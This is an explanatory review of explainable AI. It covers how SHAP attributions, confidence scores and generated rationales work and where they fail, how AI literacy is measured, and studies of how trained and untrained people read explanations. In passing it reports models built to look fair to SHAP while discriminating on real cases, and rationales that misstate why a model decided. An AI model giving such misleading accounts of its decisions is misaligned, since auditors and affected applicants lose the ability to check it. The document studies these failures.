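# How AI literacy and machine-learning training affect the way people read model explanations

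## What can a model explanation tell its reader?

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems are machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data and may combine their inputs in ways their builders cannot follow. Developers therefore often attach an explanation to the output. A lending model may come with a bar chart of the facts that raised or lowered an applicant's score, a diagnostic model may show a percentage beside its diagnosis, and a chatbot may write a paragraph of reasons.

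The readers of these explanations differ in what they know. Some have an AI background, meaning they have formally studied or worked in AI or machine learning. AI literacy is broader and covers the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and critically evaluate AI, with or without technical training. It is hard to settle whether either one helps people read explanations better, because a person can like an explanation without understanding it, and can understand it without making better decisions. The answer also depends on how much a reader can justifiably conclude from an explanation, which varies considerably among the main kinds.

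### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a score for how much it moved the model's output. LIME and SHAP are the methods used most in studies of how people read these scores. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output on each, fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs and reports the weights. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

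A model might, for example, estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan from their income and debt. With neither input known, it gives 0.50, its average estimate for past applicants. It gives 0.70 with only this applicant's income, 0.40 with only the debt, and 0.66 with both. The attribution divides the rise of 0.16 between the two inputs. How much each input changes the estimate depends on which is added first, so the Shapley rule averages each input's contribution over both orders.

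| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.66 − 0.40 = +0.26 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.23 | −0.07 |

The two averages sum to 0.16, as they must. The procedure is the same with more inputs. If v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in the set S, then adding input i changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i is the mean of this change over every order in which the inputs can be added.

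A reader of this chart can infer that the model's output for the applicant was above its average, that income raised it and that debt lowered it. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only division of this additive kind that meets three conditions. Two of them matter to a reader. The inputs' scores add up to the output, and an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But +0.23 and −0.07 are averages over the two orders, and neither is the change that occurred in either order.

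The explanation doesn't show whether the prediction is right. All four numbers in the calculation are outputs of the model, and the calculation doesn't use the applicant's actual repayment record. Two applicants with the same income and debt get the same chart even if one repays and the other defaults, and a badly built model produces attributions as tidy as a good one's. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

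The scores also don't show that income causes repayment. High earners may repay because they hold steady jobs, and the model would still use income if it were only correlated with job security. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, warns against reading the scores as causes. They simulated the customers of a subscription business, so that they knew the true causes of renewal, and then trained a model to predict who would renew. SHAP gave bug reports a positive role because customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one had a negative effect, but heavy users, who valued the product, encountered and reported more bugs. Discounts had a negative attribution despite their small positive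 effect, because the sales staff gave the largest discounts to the customers they expected to lose. The model was fine for predicting renewal, but a manager who treated the SHAP scores as advice would introduce bugs and cut discounts, both of which would reduce renewals.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a similar medical example, in which a carbohydrate-rich breakfast receives a negative attribution in a model that predicts diabetes. This is more likely because information about the breakfast helps the model correct for a distortion in another input than because the meal protects against diabetes.

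Third, income's contribution of +0.23 does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the score further, even within the model. Kumar and colleagues give a one-input counterexample, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value is +2. This is the model's maximum output, so any change in x would lower it, though the person might well conclude from the +2 that a larger x would help.

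In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores sum to the gap between the model's output and a baseline average, and which score each input on its own effect alone when the model simply adds up separate effects. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading these scores can guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, because the scores depend partly on how the model behaves far from the case being explained. Two models can respond in opposite directions to a small change in this applicant's data and still produce the same scores, because differences in how they behave elsewhere can offset the differences here.

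This is a worst-case result, so it leaves room for attributions to be informative about a particular model. If the model is a plain weighted sum of independent inputs, for instance, each score equals the input's weight times its distance from the average, as Lundberg and Lee note, and a reader who knows the average can work out which way the input pushes. The sign alone is not enough even there: a debt below the average earns a positive score, although a larger debt would lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and they point to a clinical-trial study whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem rules out that inference in general. Their remedy is simple: to learn what the model would do with a higher income, enter a higher income and run it again. (That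 still gives the model's response, and the applicant's real chance of repaying may not follow it.)

The chart also leaves out the choices behind it. The 0.50 came from averaging over past applicants. If the bank had averaged over approved applicants only and got 0.75, the attributions for the same prediction of 0.66 would have had to sum to −0.09. The software must also fill in the inputs it treats as unknown. It can draw debts from all past applicants, or only from those with incomes like this applicant's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two methods can give very different attributions when inputs are correlated, as they usually are. If the software matches on income, an input that the model ignores can still get a nonzero attribution because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Drawing from all past applicants prevents this, but the software then runs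 the model on combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally among real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the attributions looked fair.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Each input requires a comparison for every subset of the others, which for 16 inputs means 32,768 subsets per input, so the software often estimates the values from a sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran the procedure on a model trained on German credit records. For one applicant, whom the model rejected with high confidence, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run for the same applicant and model ranked savings, checking account status and credit history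 highest. They used 100 background records per run, a size common in SHAP's tutorials. Larger samples may make the ranking more stable but require more computation, and a reader who sees only one chart cannot tell how stable its ranking is.

### Confidence scores and other numbers

A confidence score is a number that is supposed to express how likely an output is to be correct. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, produces one with almost no extra work. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the model computes one score per category, the scores sum to 1 and the category with the highest score becomes the answer. The loan model's 0.66 for "will repay" thus leaves 0.34 for "will default". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get a score from a language model. A developer with access to the model's internals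 can compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of text. Anyone else can ask the model to write down a percentage.

Neither route guarantees that the number is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the predictions are correct. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) gives the usual example, in which 90 of 100 predictions made with a probability of 0.9 should turn out correct. If a bank checks 100 such predictions and finds 70 correct, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level, and a sensible reader would treat its 0.9 as 0.7. Only checking the predictions against outcomes can reveal this.

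Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it does not show which 10 of the 100 are wrong. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. If 60 per cent of applicants repay, a model that outputs 0.60 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between applicants.

Conversely, a model's probabilities can be badly wrong and still have some value as a ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to pick open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The average probability for the 87 problems that passed an audit was 0.617, but the model solved 9 of them, or 10.3 per cent. It solved 3 of the 8 problems it had rated between 0.80 and 0.89, and 2 of the 42 it had rated below 0.60.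 This suggests the ranking had some value, though nine successes, several of them closely related, are a small base for that conclusion.

A reader cannot judge whether a stated probability is well calibrated from the type of model that produced it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but poorly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored each by the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and result. The most accurate model and the best calibrated one both scored 0.103 to three decimals, so the difference between them, which the researchers stress, is small. It matters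 more that five of the 15 scored worse than a guesser who picks at random among the four options and always states 25 per cent.

A confidence percentage that a language model writes, such as "95%", calls for particular care because it may reflect little of the model's internal information about whether it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it examined had a fairly accurate internal signal of whether they were right, but their stated confidence varied almost independently of that signal.

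Other numbers need even more context. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, give the example of an F1-score of 0.66. The F1-score is a common summary of a classifier's performance that combines two kinds of error. A reader can make little of a score of 0.66 without knowing how many categories there were, how evenly the cases were divided among them, how hard the task has proved in the past and how serious each kind of error would be.

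### Generated rationales and faithfulness

A generated rationale is a justification that a model writes for an output in ordinary language. Some systems have a separate component for writing rationales, which engineers train on explanations that people wrote. A general language model writes a rationale the same way it writes anything else, by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. Words in the rationale can influence the answer only if they come before it, because they are then part of the text that the model continues.

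*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) uses rationale generation, a technique that produces what a person might have said while thinking aloud through the same actions. The robot in the experiment chose its moves by comparing Q-values, numerical estimates of how good each action is. The paper recommends rationale generation for non-experts because a sentence of reasons in the robot's voice is easy to follow, but that sentence is a translation into human terms, not a transcript of deliberation.

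Such a sentence may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A component that learns from human-written explanations learns to sound like them, but nothing in that training ties its words to the model's computation. Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant because of a postcode, and the accompanying text reads "debt is high relative to income". The text may be true, and high debt may be an excellent reason to refuse a loan, but the explanation is unfaithful because debt did not produce the refusal. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates an accurate description of how the model decided from a sound argument for the answer.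 If the model decided for bad reasons, a faithful explanation will give those bad reasons.

Readers will not find the problem by reading the text more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The explanation has to be tested against the model. One can change the debt figure, leave the postcode alone and see whether the output changes, or delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision stays the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check counts only if it could have refuted the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and doubt that any explanation simpler than the model will ever be strictly faithful, since it must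 lose information. This applies to feature attributions as much as to prose.

They also warn that, in any experiment with human readers, better decisions don't prove that an explanation was faithful or that anyone understood the model. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

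### What training might change

Almost everything above is in the technical literature, and some of it is in the manual of the most popular tool, so it is reasonable to expect people with an AI background to see limits that others miss. They may know that an attribution describes the model rather than the world, that someone has to test a confidence score against outcomes, and that fluent text is easy to produce. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork at one company that fits this expectation. Business analysts there took a model's accuracy score as a verdict of good or bad, while the data scientists examined it for the kinds of error the model made.

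The reverse is also plausible. Training makes numbers and charts familiar, and familiarity can encourage a heuristic, or mental shortcut, of assuming that technical-looking output has sound reasoning behind it. A data scientist recognizes a Shapley value of +0.23 as a kind of number that is usually useful, while someone who has never seen one may ignore it. If so, the people best equipped to question a technical-looking explanation are also the most inclined to believe it. A study by Gleaves and colleagues provides weak evidence for this. Participants who were more familiar with machine learning felt better supported by the systems they tried and more able to discover patterns, but this did not necessarily translate into meaningful insights. The analysis rests on only 38 people, and the estimated effect of currently using machine-learning tools on the sense of discovery was 0.49 with a standard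 error of 0.32, which is compatible with no effect.

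## How do researchers measure AI knowledge and good use of explanations?

Gleaves and colleagues compared people by how familiar they were with machine learning. Other researchers have used courses taken, occupation, frequency of AI use, self-ratings or knowledge tests. These measures can give different results for the same person. For example, a nurse who uses a chatbot every day may know nothing about how chatbots are trained. Studies also differ in whether they record people's opinion of an explanation, their understanding of it or their decisions. Two studies of "AI knowledge" and "explanations" can therefore have opposite results without contradicting each other.

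### Training, occupation and frequency of use

Formal training and occupation are the closest measures of an AI background, and researchers often record each with a single question. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, divided its respondents into 837 trained and 1,069 untrained. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan about earlier AI literacy learning, and 186 of the 288 analyzed reported some. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show what the learning covered, since a teacher who attended a workshop on writing prompts and one who took a university course in machine learning could both say yes.

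Occupation has a similar problem. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025), 514 German-speaking adults chose their field from a list, and 105 chose informatics or data science. That category could include both people who train models and people who maintain office networks. The researchers still expected participants with a computer science background to do better on their knowledge test, and used this as one check on whether the test worked. They separately recorded how often participants used AI, on a scale from "almost never" to "daily".

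Researchers need to measure how often people use AI separately from what they know about it, because using a chatbot reveals little about how developers train one. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. For a language model, most of the examples are pieces of text to continue. This happens before the user types anything, and the user sees only a question and an answer. Practice may teach people which requests work and which mistakes are common, but it doesn't show them why a model can write a fluent justification for a false claim, or what a stated confidence of 95 per cent is based on. Users also often never find out whether an answer was right.

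*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) shows that people can use an AI tool without knowing basic facts about it. It covers 116 students and employees who had used both ChatGPT and their university's own chatbot. Nearly half used ChatGPT at least several times a week. On a short test about how the university's service worked, 21.6 per cent answered every question correctly and 14.7 per cent answered none correctly. The test covered only that service, so it didn't measure knowledge of machine learning in general.

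### Self-rated and tested AI literacy

Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, reviewed 150 documents to find out what experts think non-technical learners should know about AI and what such learners already believe. They define AI literacy as a set of competencies that lets people critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. These competencies include recognizing whether a technology uses AI and knowing which problems suit AI and which call for human skills. They don't require programming, because most people who deal with AI in daily life will never need to program it and the requirement would put many learners off.

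This definition describes abilities, which most researchers have measured by asking people whether they have them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Lintner that found 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 were self-ratings and three were tests.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same teachers both a self-rating scale and a test. On the scale, the teachers rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" and "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology". The test has 25 multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations. In one question, teachers choose which of four tasks about a video game would suit a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its wording more varied. The options are brainstorming new costume designs, writing a guide to the game's maps, listing the characters' abilities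 and setting out a winning strategy. The right answer is brainstorming, because variety helps with that task but could introduce errors into the other three.

The teachers' self-ratings were only weakly correlated with their test scores. Zhang and colleagues divided the self-ratings into four factors and the test into three, and the 12 correlations between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some groups of teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves, and others were about right.

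Results from German-speaking adults are similar. The test by Markus and colleagues has 51 questions, and its scores correlated at 0.58 with answers to questions from other knowledge tests but at only 0.04 with self-rated literacy. Verí combined this study with two others and estimated an average correlation of 0.055, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.047 to 0.156. That estimate is fragile because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale. The largest study, which has 77 per cent of the weight, also reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. The evidence is too limited to establish the true correlation, but it doesn't support using a self-rating in place of a test.

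One reason for the mismatch is that people need some knowledge of a subject to see how much they don't know. A teacher who has never heard of temperature settings can't consider them when rating their own knowledge. Self-ratings still have some value, and those about habits may be more useful than those about knowledge. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about how people check and reflect on AI outputs. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a language model.

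Inaccurate self-assessment can also affect decisions directly. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems with AI advice and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. Researchers who use self-rated knowledge may therefore attribute the effects of confidence to expertise.

Even a good test of AI literacy may not measure how well people read model explanations. The temperature question doesn't involve an explanation of a model's output, and a teacher could answer it correctly and still misread an income score of +0.23 as meaning that a higher income would raise the estimate.

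### Perception, comprehension and reliance

Perception is what people think of an explanation. Researchers measure it with ratings of trust, usefulness or satisfaction, or by asking people to rank several explanations. Comprehension is whether people draw correct inferences from an explanation. For the loan model's chart, researchers might ask whether the scores show that paying off debt would raise the estimate (they don't). Reliance is what people do with the model's output. To measure it, researchers record whether people accept or reject outputs that the researchers already know are right or wrong.

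AI knowledge can change one of these without the others. Verí reports that in Klein-Avraham and colleagues' study of 800 adults in Israel, people who knew more about how to assess AI-generated knowledge trusted generative AI less. This difference in perception doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong answers or were just more wary of all answers.

Understanding an explanation doesn't necessarily improve decisions either, because even a reader who understands the loan model's chart perfectly can't tell from it whether the prediction is right.

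Preferences can also be a poor guide to what people would let a system do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisors that responded to everyday moral dilemmas. When participants chose which one to consult, they most often picked the advisor that appealed to their own values but recommended the option those values counted against. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisors for new tasks. Participants chose no advisor 12 per cent of the time when the task was consultation, and 38 per cent of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and had no agreed right answers, so these choices can't show whether anyone relied on the advice well.

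To judge whether people use explanations well, a study needs a standard of correctness. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is correct. A different standard, mentioned by He and colleagues, is that people should rely on a system when it is more accurate than they are. The two standards can conflict. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and a person working alone is right 60 per cent of the time and can't tell which of the model's outputs are wrong. Following the model every time is then sensible, although it means accepting all its errors. Counts of over-reliance and under-reliance describe how decisions turned out, and someone can accept a wrong output for good reasons.

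Acceptance is also hard to separate from agreement. Someone who already thinks a car is overpriced may accept an AI's matching verdict without relying on it. Researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, but this changes the behaviour they want to measure. He and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions of this kind, including having people answer first, reduced over-reliance.

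### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

If a lesson about AI makes people accept fewer wrong outputs, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may now reject more outputs, whether right or wrong. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

The theory assumes that each output gives the reader an impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs make a better impression on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reader accepts any output whose impression is above some cut-off. That cut-off is the reader's acceptance threshold, a general readiness to accept outputs whether they are right or wrong. Discrimination is the ability to accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones, and it depends on how far apart the average impressions are. The usual measure of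 discrimination is d′, pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(rate of accepting correct outputs) − z(rate of accepting wrong outputs)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the area under the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0, and 80 per cent lies below 0.84, so z(0.80) = 0.84. A person who accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. A second measure, c, describes the threshold for accepting an output. It is the average of the same two z-values with the sign reversed, so a person with a lower c accepts outputs more readily.

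An appropriate response is to accept a correct output or reject a wrong one. In an invented example, people see 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs. Before any lesson, they accept 80 per cent of the correct ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. After a general warning that AI makes mistakes, they accept 70 and 40 per cent. After a lesson that instead teaches them to recognize a particular kind of error, they accept 80 and 36 per cent.

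| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Appropriate responses out of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a lesson | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 40 + 25 = 65 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After the general warning | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 35 + 30 = 65 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After the lesson on errors | 40 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 40 + 32 = 72 | 1.20 | −0.24 |

After the general warning, people accept five fewer wrong outputs but also reject five more correct ones, so the number of appropriate responses stays at 65. Reporting only the drop in over-reliance would make the warning look successful, even though it raised the threshold for accepting outputs and slightly lowered discrimination. The lesson on errors also makes people somewhat stricter, but all the additional rejections are of wrong outputs, and d′ rises to 1.20.

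The warning substantially lowers the share of appropriate responses if the AI is usually right. Suppose people keep the same acceptance rates and 95 of every 100 outputs are correct. Before the warning, they would accept 76 of the 95 correct outputs and reject 2.5 of the 5 wrong ones, so 78.5 per cent of their responses would be appropriate. After it, they would accept 66.5 and reject 3, for a total of 69.5 per cent. The lesson on errors would instead raise the share slightly, from 78.5 to 79.2 per cent. In practice the acceptance rates might change, because people who notice that a system is nearly always right may accept its outputs more readily.

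Per 100 outputs, the warning prevents 0.5 cases of over-reliance and adds 9.5 cases of under-reliance, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That could be true of a missed cancer but is unlikely to be true of a film recommendation.

The share of appropriate responses can also overstate a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would score 95 per cent here.

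Estimates of d′ are imprecise when samples are small. If one reader judged 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs, the standard error of a d′ of 0.84 would be about 0.27, so neither the fall to 0.78 nor the rise to 1.20 would be strong evidence of a real change. Studies therefore need many readers and enough wrong outputs, which are scarce when an experiment uses a realistic, mostly accurate AI.

### Higher acceptance without better discrimination

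An experiment on used-car prices shows why the distinction matters. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications, and three car experts determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 12 of the 16, and gave participants no feedback.

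The study had four groups of 60 participants. The first saw only the overall advice. The second also saw the model's separate results from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The third saw the overall advice with a short generated rationale. The fourth saw the overall advice and both separate results, each with its own rationale.

Judged by accuracy alone, the extra information seemed to help. People made the correct decision 61.8 per cent of the time when they saw only the overall advice and 66.9 per cent of the time when they saw everything. In the planned test of rationales, showing them raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent.

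Accuracy was higher with the fullest display than with the simplest because people followed the AI more often in general, and the AI was right three times out of four. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, while acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2 to 64.6 per cent. With the same acceptance rates and an AI that was right half the time, accuracy would have barely differed, at 55.8 per cent with the simplest display and 56.4 per cent with the fullest.

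On the measures used in the invented example, d′ was 0.31 with the simplest display and 0.38 with the fullest, while c fell from −0.31 to −0.56. The difference in d′ is about half its standard error, even if every decision is treated as independent. Discrimination may still have improved modestly, since each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, but the clear change was in the threshold. All four groups scored below the 75 per cent they would have achieved by following the AI every time.

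The researchers also found that people were persuaded partly by agreement between the photograph verdict and the specification verdict. The verdicts agreed for half of the listings and conflicted for the other half, but the overall advice was right 75 per cent of the time in both halves, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Showing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing. Participants may have treated agreement as independent confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its errors. Mishra and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but say that their design can't establish it.

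The experiment also measured AI knowledge by averaging people's self-ratings on three questions about their familiarity with AI. People one standard deviation higher on this measure had 1.05 times the odds of a correct decision, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.97 to 1.14, so the data are compatible with no relationship. This is weak evidence about training, because the measure was a self-rating and the outcome was accuracy, which depends both on how well people tell right advice from wrong and on how readily they accept advice. For example, people who rated themselves more familiar with used-car prices rejected more of the wrong advice but made no more correct decisions overall. They may have been readier to reject any advice.

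## Why do people with and without AI training both trust numbers they cannot interpret?

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) reported that people with and without an AI background both have unwarranted faith in numbers, though to different extents and for different reasons. The final version, *The Who in XAI*, appeared in 2024 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. It remains the most direct comparison of how the two groups see AI explanations. The study measured only perception, so it doesn't show whether the numbers would have led people to make worse decisions.

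*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a case study in which people familiar with the technical side of computing seemed to differ from others in how understandable they found explanations and how much confidence they took from them. The paper proposed showing the same explanations to two contrasting groups, such as the engineers and the passengers of self-driving cars. Ehsan and colleagues later acted on this proposal by showing the same explanations to computing students and online workers.

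### Three robots with the same behaviour

Participants imagined being stranded on another planet, inside a protective dome, with their food in a depot they couldn't reach. Three robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch it. Participants couldn't control the robots. They watched six videos of them, which included both successes and failures.

The three robots made identical moves and differed only in colour, shape and what they displayed as they moved. The rationale robot gave reasons in ordinary language. The action robot announced each move, as in "I will move right". The numerical robot displayed unlabelled numbers. The researchers intended only the rationales to justify the moves and included the other two displays for comparison.

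The trained group was 96 undergraduates in an AI course at a large American university. They had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the robots, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The untrained group was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone was 25 or younger. A screening test had two questions on programming and three on AI. Students had to get at least four right and averaged 4.73, while workers could get at most one right and averaged 0.91. The workers also had to report that they knew nothing about programming or AI and had never taken an AI class. In this study, an "AI background" means coursework and a passing score, and professional experience was not required.

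After the videos, participants ranked the robots from first to third on five questions: how understandable the explanations were, how confident they felt in each robot's ability to do its task, how intelligent each robot was, how friendly it was, and how willing they were to give it another chance. They couldn't give ties and had to write a reason for each ranking.

### What a Q-value can and cannot tell a reader

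The numbers were Q-values. The robots had learned by Q-learning, in which the software keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation. The entry estimates the total reward the robot will collect if it takes that action now and the best available action at every later step, with distant rewards counting for less. After each move during training, the software updates the entry for action a in situation s:

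new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot just received, and best Q(s′) is the highest entry for the situation it moved into. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets how much one experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the entry for "move right" is 6. The robot moves right, receives no reward and reaches a spot where the best entry is 9. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the new entry is 6 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 9 − 6) = 7.05. The software overwrites the 6 and keeps no record of why the value rose.

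A trained robot takes the action with the highest Q-value. Someone who knows which number belongs to which action can therefore predict the next move and see how close the alternatives were, but can't see why one action scored higher. A long, safe route and a short, dangerous one can have the same value. Suppose that reaching food gives a reward of 10, hitting a boulder gives −10, and each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. A safe route that reaches the food on the third move has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A single move with a 90.5 per cent chance of reaching the food and a 9.5 per cent chance of hitting a boulder also has a value of 8.1.

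Participants had even less information, because nobody told them that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action. At most, they could look for a pattern between the numbers and the robot's moves. The display was faithful, since these values determined the robot's actions. But they also determined the other two robots' actions, so the display was no reason to think the numerical robot was more capable.

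### How the two groups ranked the robots

Both groups ranked the rationale robot highest overall. The students placed it above each of the others on every question, but the workers reliably placed it above the action robot only for friendliness.

The groups disagreed more about the other two robots. Across all five questions, the students' odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were 2.15 times the workers' odds. For example, if 25 per cent of workers had ranked it above last place, about 42 per cent of students would have done so. The workers' odds of giving the action robot a higher rank were 1.99 times the students'.

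The table shows where Ehsan and colleagues found these differences. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, so small values count as evidence of a difference.

| Question | Students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher, relative to workers' | Students: numerical or action robot? | Workers: numerical or action robot? |
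|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 8.8 (p = 0.006) | Action (p = 0.002) | Action (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence | 2.1 (p = 0.029) | No clear difference (p = 0.869) | Action (p = 0.014) |
| Second chance | 2.7 (p = 0.005) | No clear difference (p = 0.902) | Action (p = 0.003) |
| Intelligence | 1.5 (p = 0.178) | Numerical (p = 0.011) | No clear difference |
| Friendliness | 2.3 (p = 0.160) | Action (p < 0.001) | Action (p < 0.001) |

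The numerical robot ranked above the action robot in only one comparison, when students judged intelligence, even though they found it harder to understand. They still ranked the rationale robot as more intelligent than the numerical robot (p = 0.021).

The workers had less confidence in the numerical robot's ability to do its task than in that of the action robot, which only announced its moves. Of the five questions, this one is the closest to trust, so it is an overstatement to say that the workers trusted the numbers. They preferred the action robot on every question except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference among the three robots.

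### Two reasons for faith in numbers

The written answers suggest that many students trusted the numbers because they took them as evidence of a method. They often couldn't follow the calculation, but they could see that there was one, whereas the action robot showed no sign of having decided anything. The numerical robot did use an algorithm, but so did the other two. One student thought the numerical robot's logic should make it succeed more often, although all three robots had made the same moves.

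Students also valued the numbers because they expected to be able to use them to debug the robot or predict its behaviour once they had worked out what the numbers meant. Several credited their AI course with helping them do this. Ehsan and colleagues consider this expectation exaggerated, because Q-values rank the actions without showing how the robot arrived at that ranking.

That criticism is fair for unlabelled numbers but a little harsh for Q-values in general. With labelled values, a developer could find a spot where the robot assigns too high a value to a step towards the lava, even if the cause lay elsewhere. The researchers suggest a display that lets users open the Q-values beneath a written rationale, partly because this could help with debugging. The students were wrong to give the robot credit for information they couldn't yet use.

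A small minority of students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. Even fewer guessed that the numbers measured expected reward. These students had at least some reason to trust the numbers. But most of the group didn't recognize the output of reinforcement learning without a label, even though they had all recently studied it. One student who worked out how the robot chose actions also wrote that they didn't understand its methodology.

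Some workers reasoned almost the opposite way and took the difficulty of the numbers as a sign of intelligence. One cited their "cryptic incomprehensibility", and another thought the robot was intelligent because its output made no sense to them. Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. These views did not make the numbers useful to them. On the other questions, they preferred the action robot because its announcements were clear and matched its moves, which they took as a sign that it was working properly. Some read its brevity as confidence.

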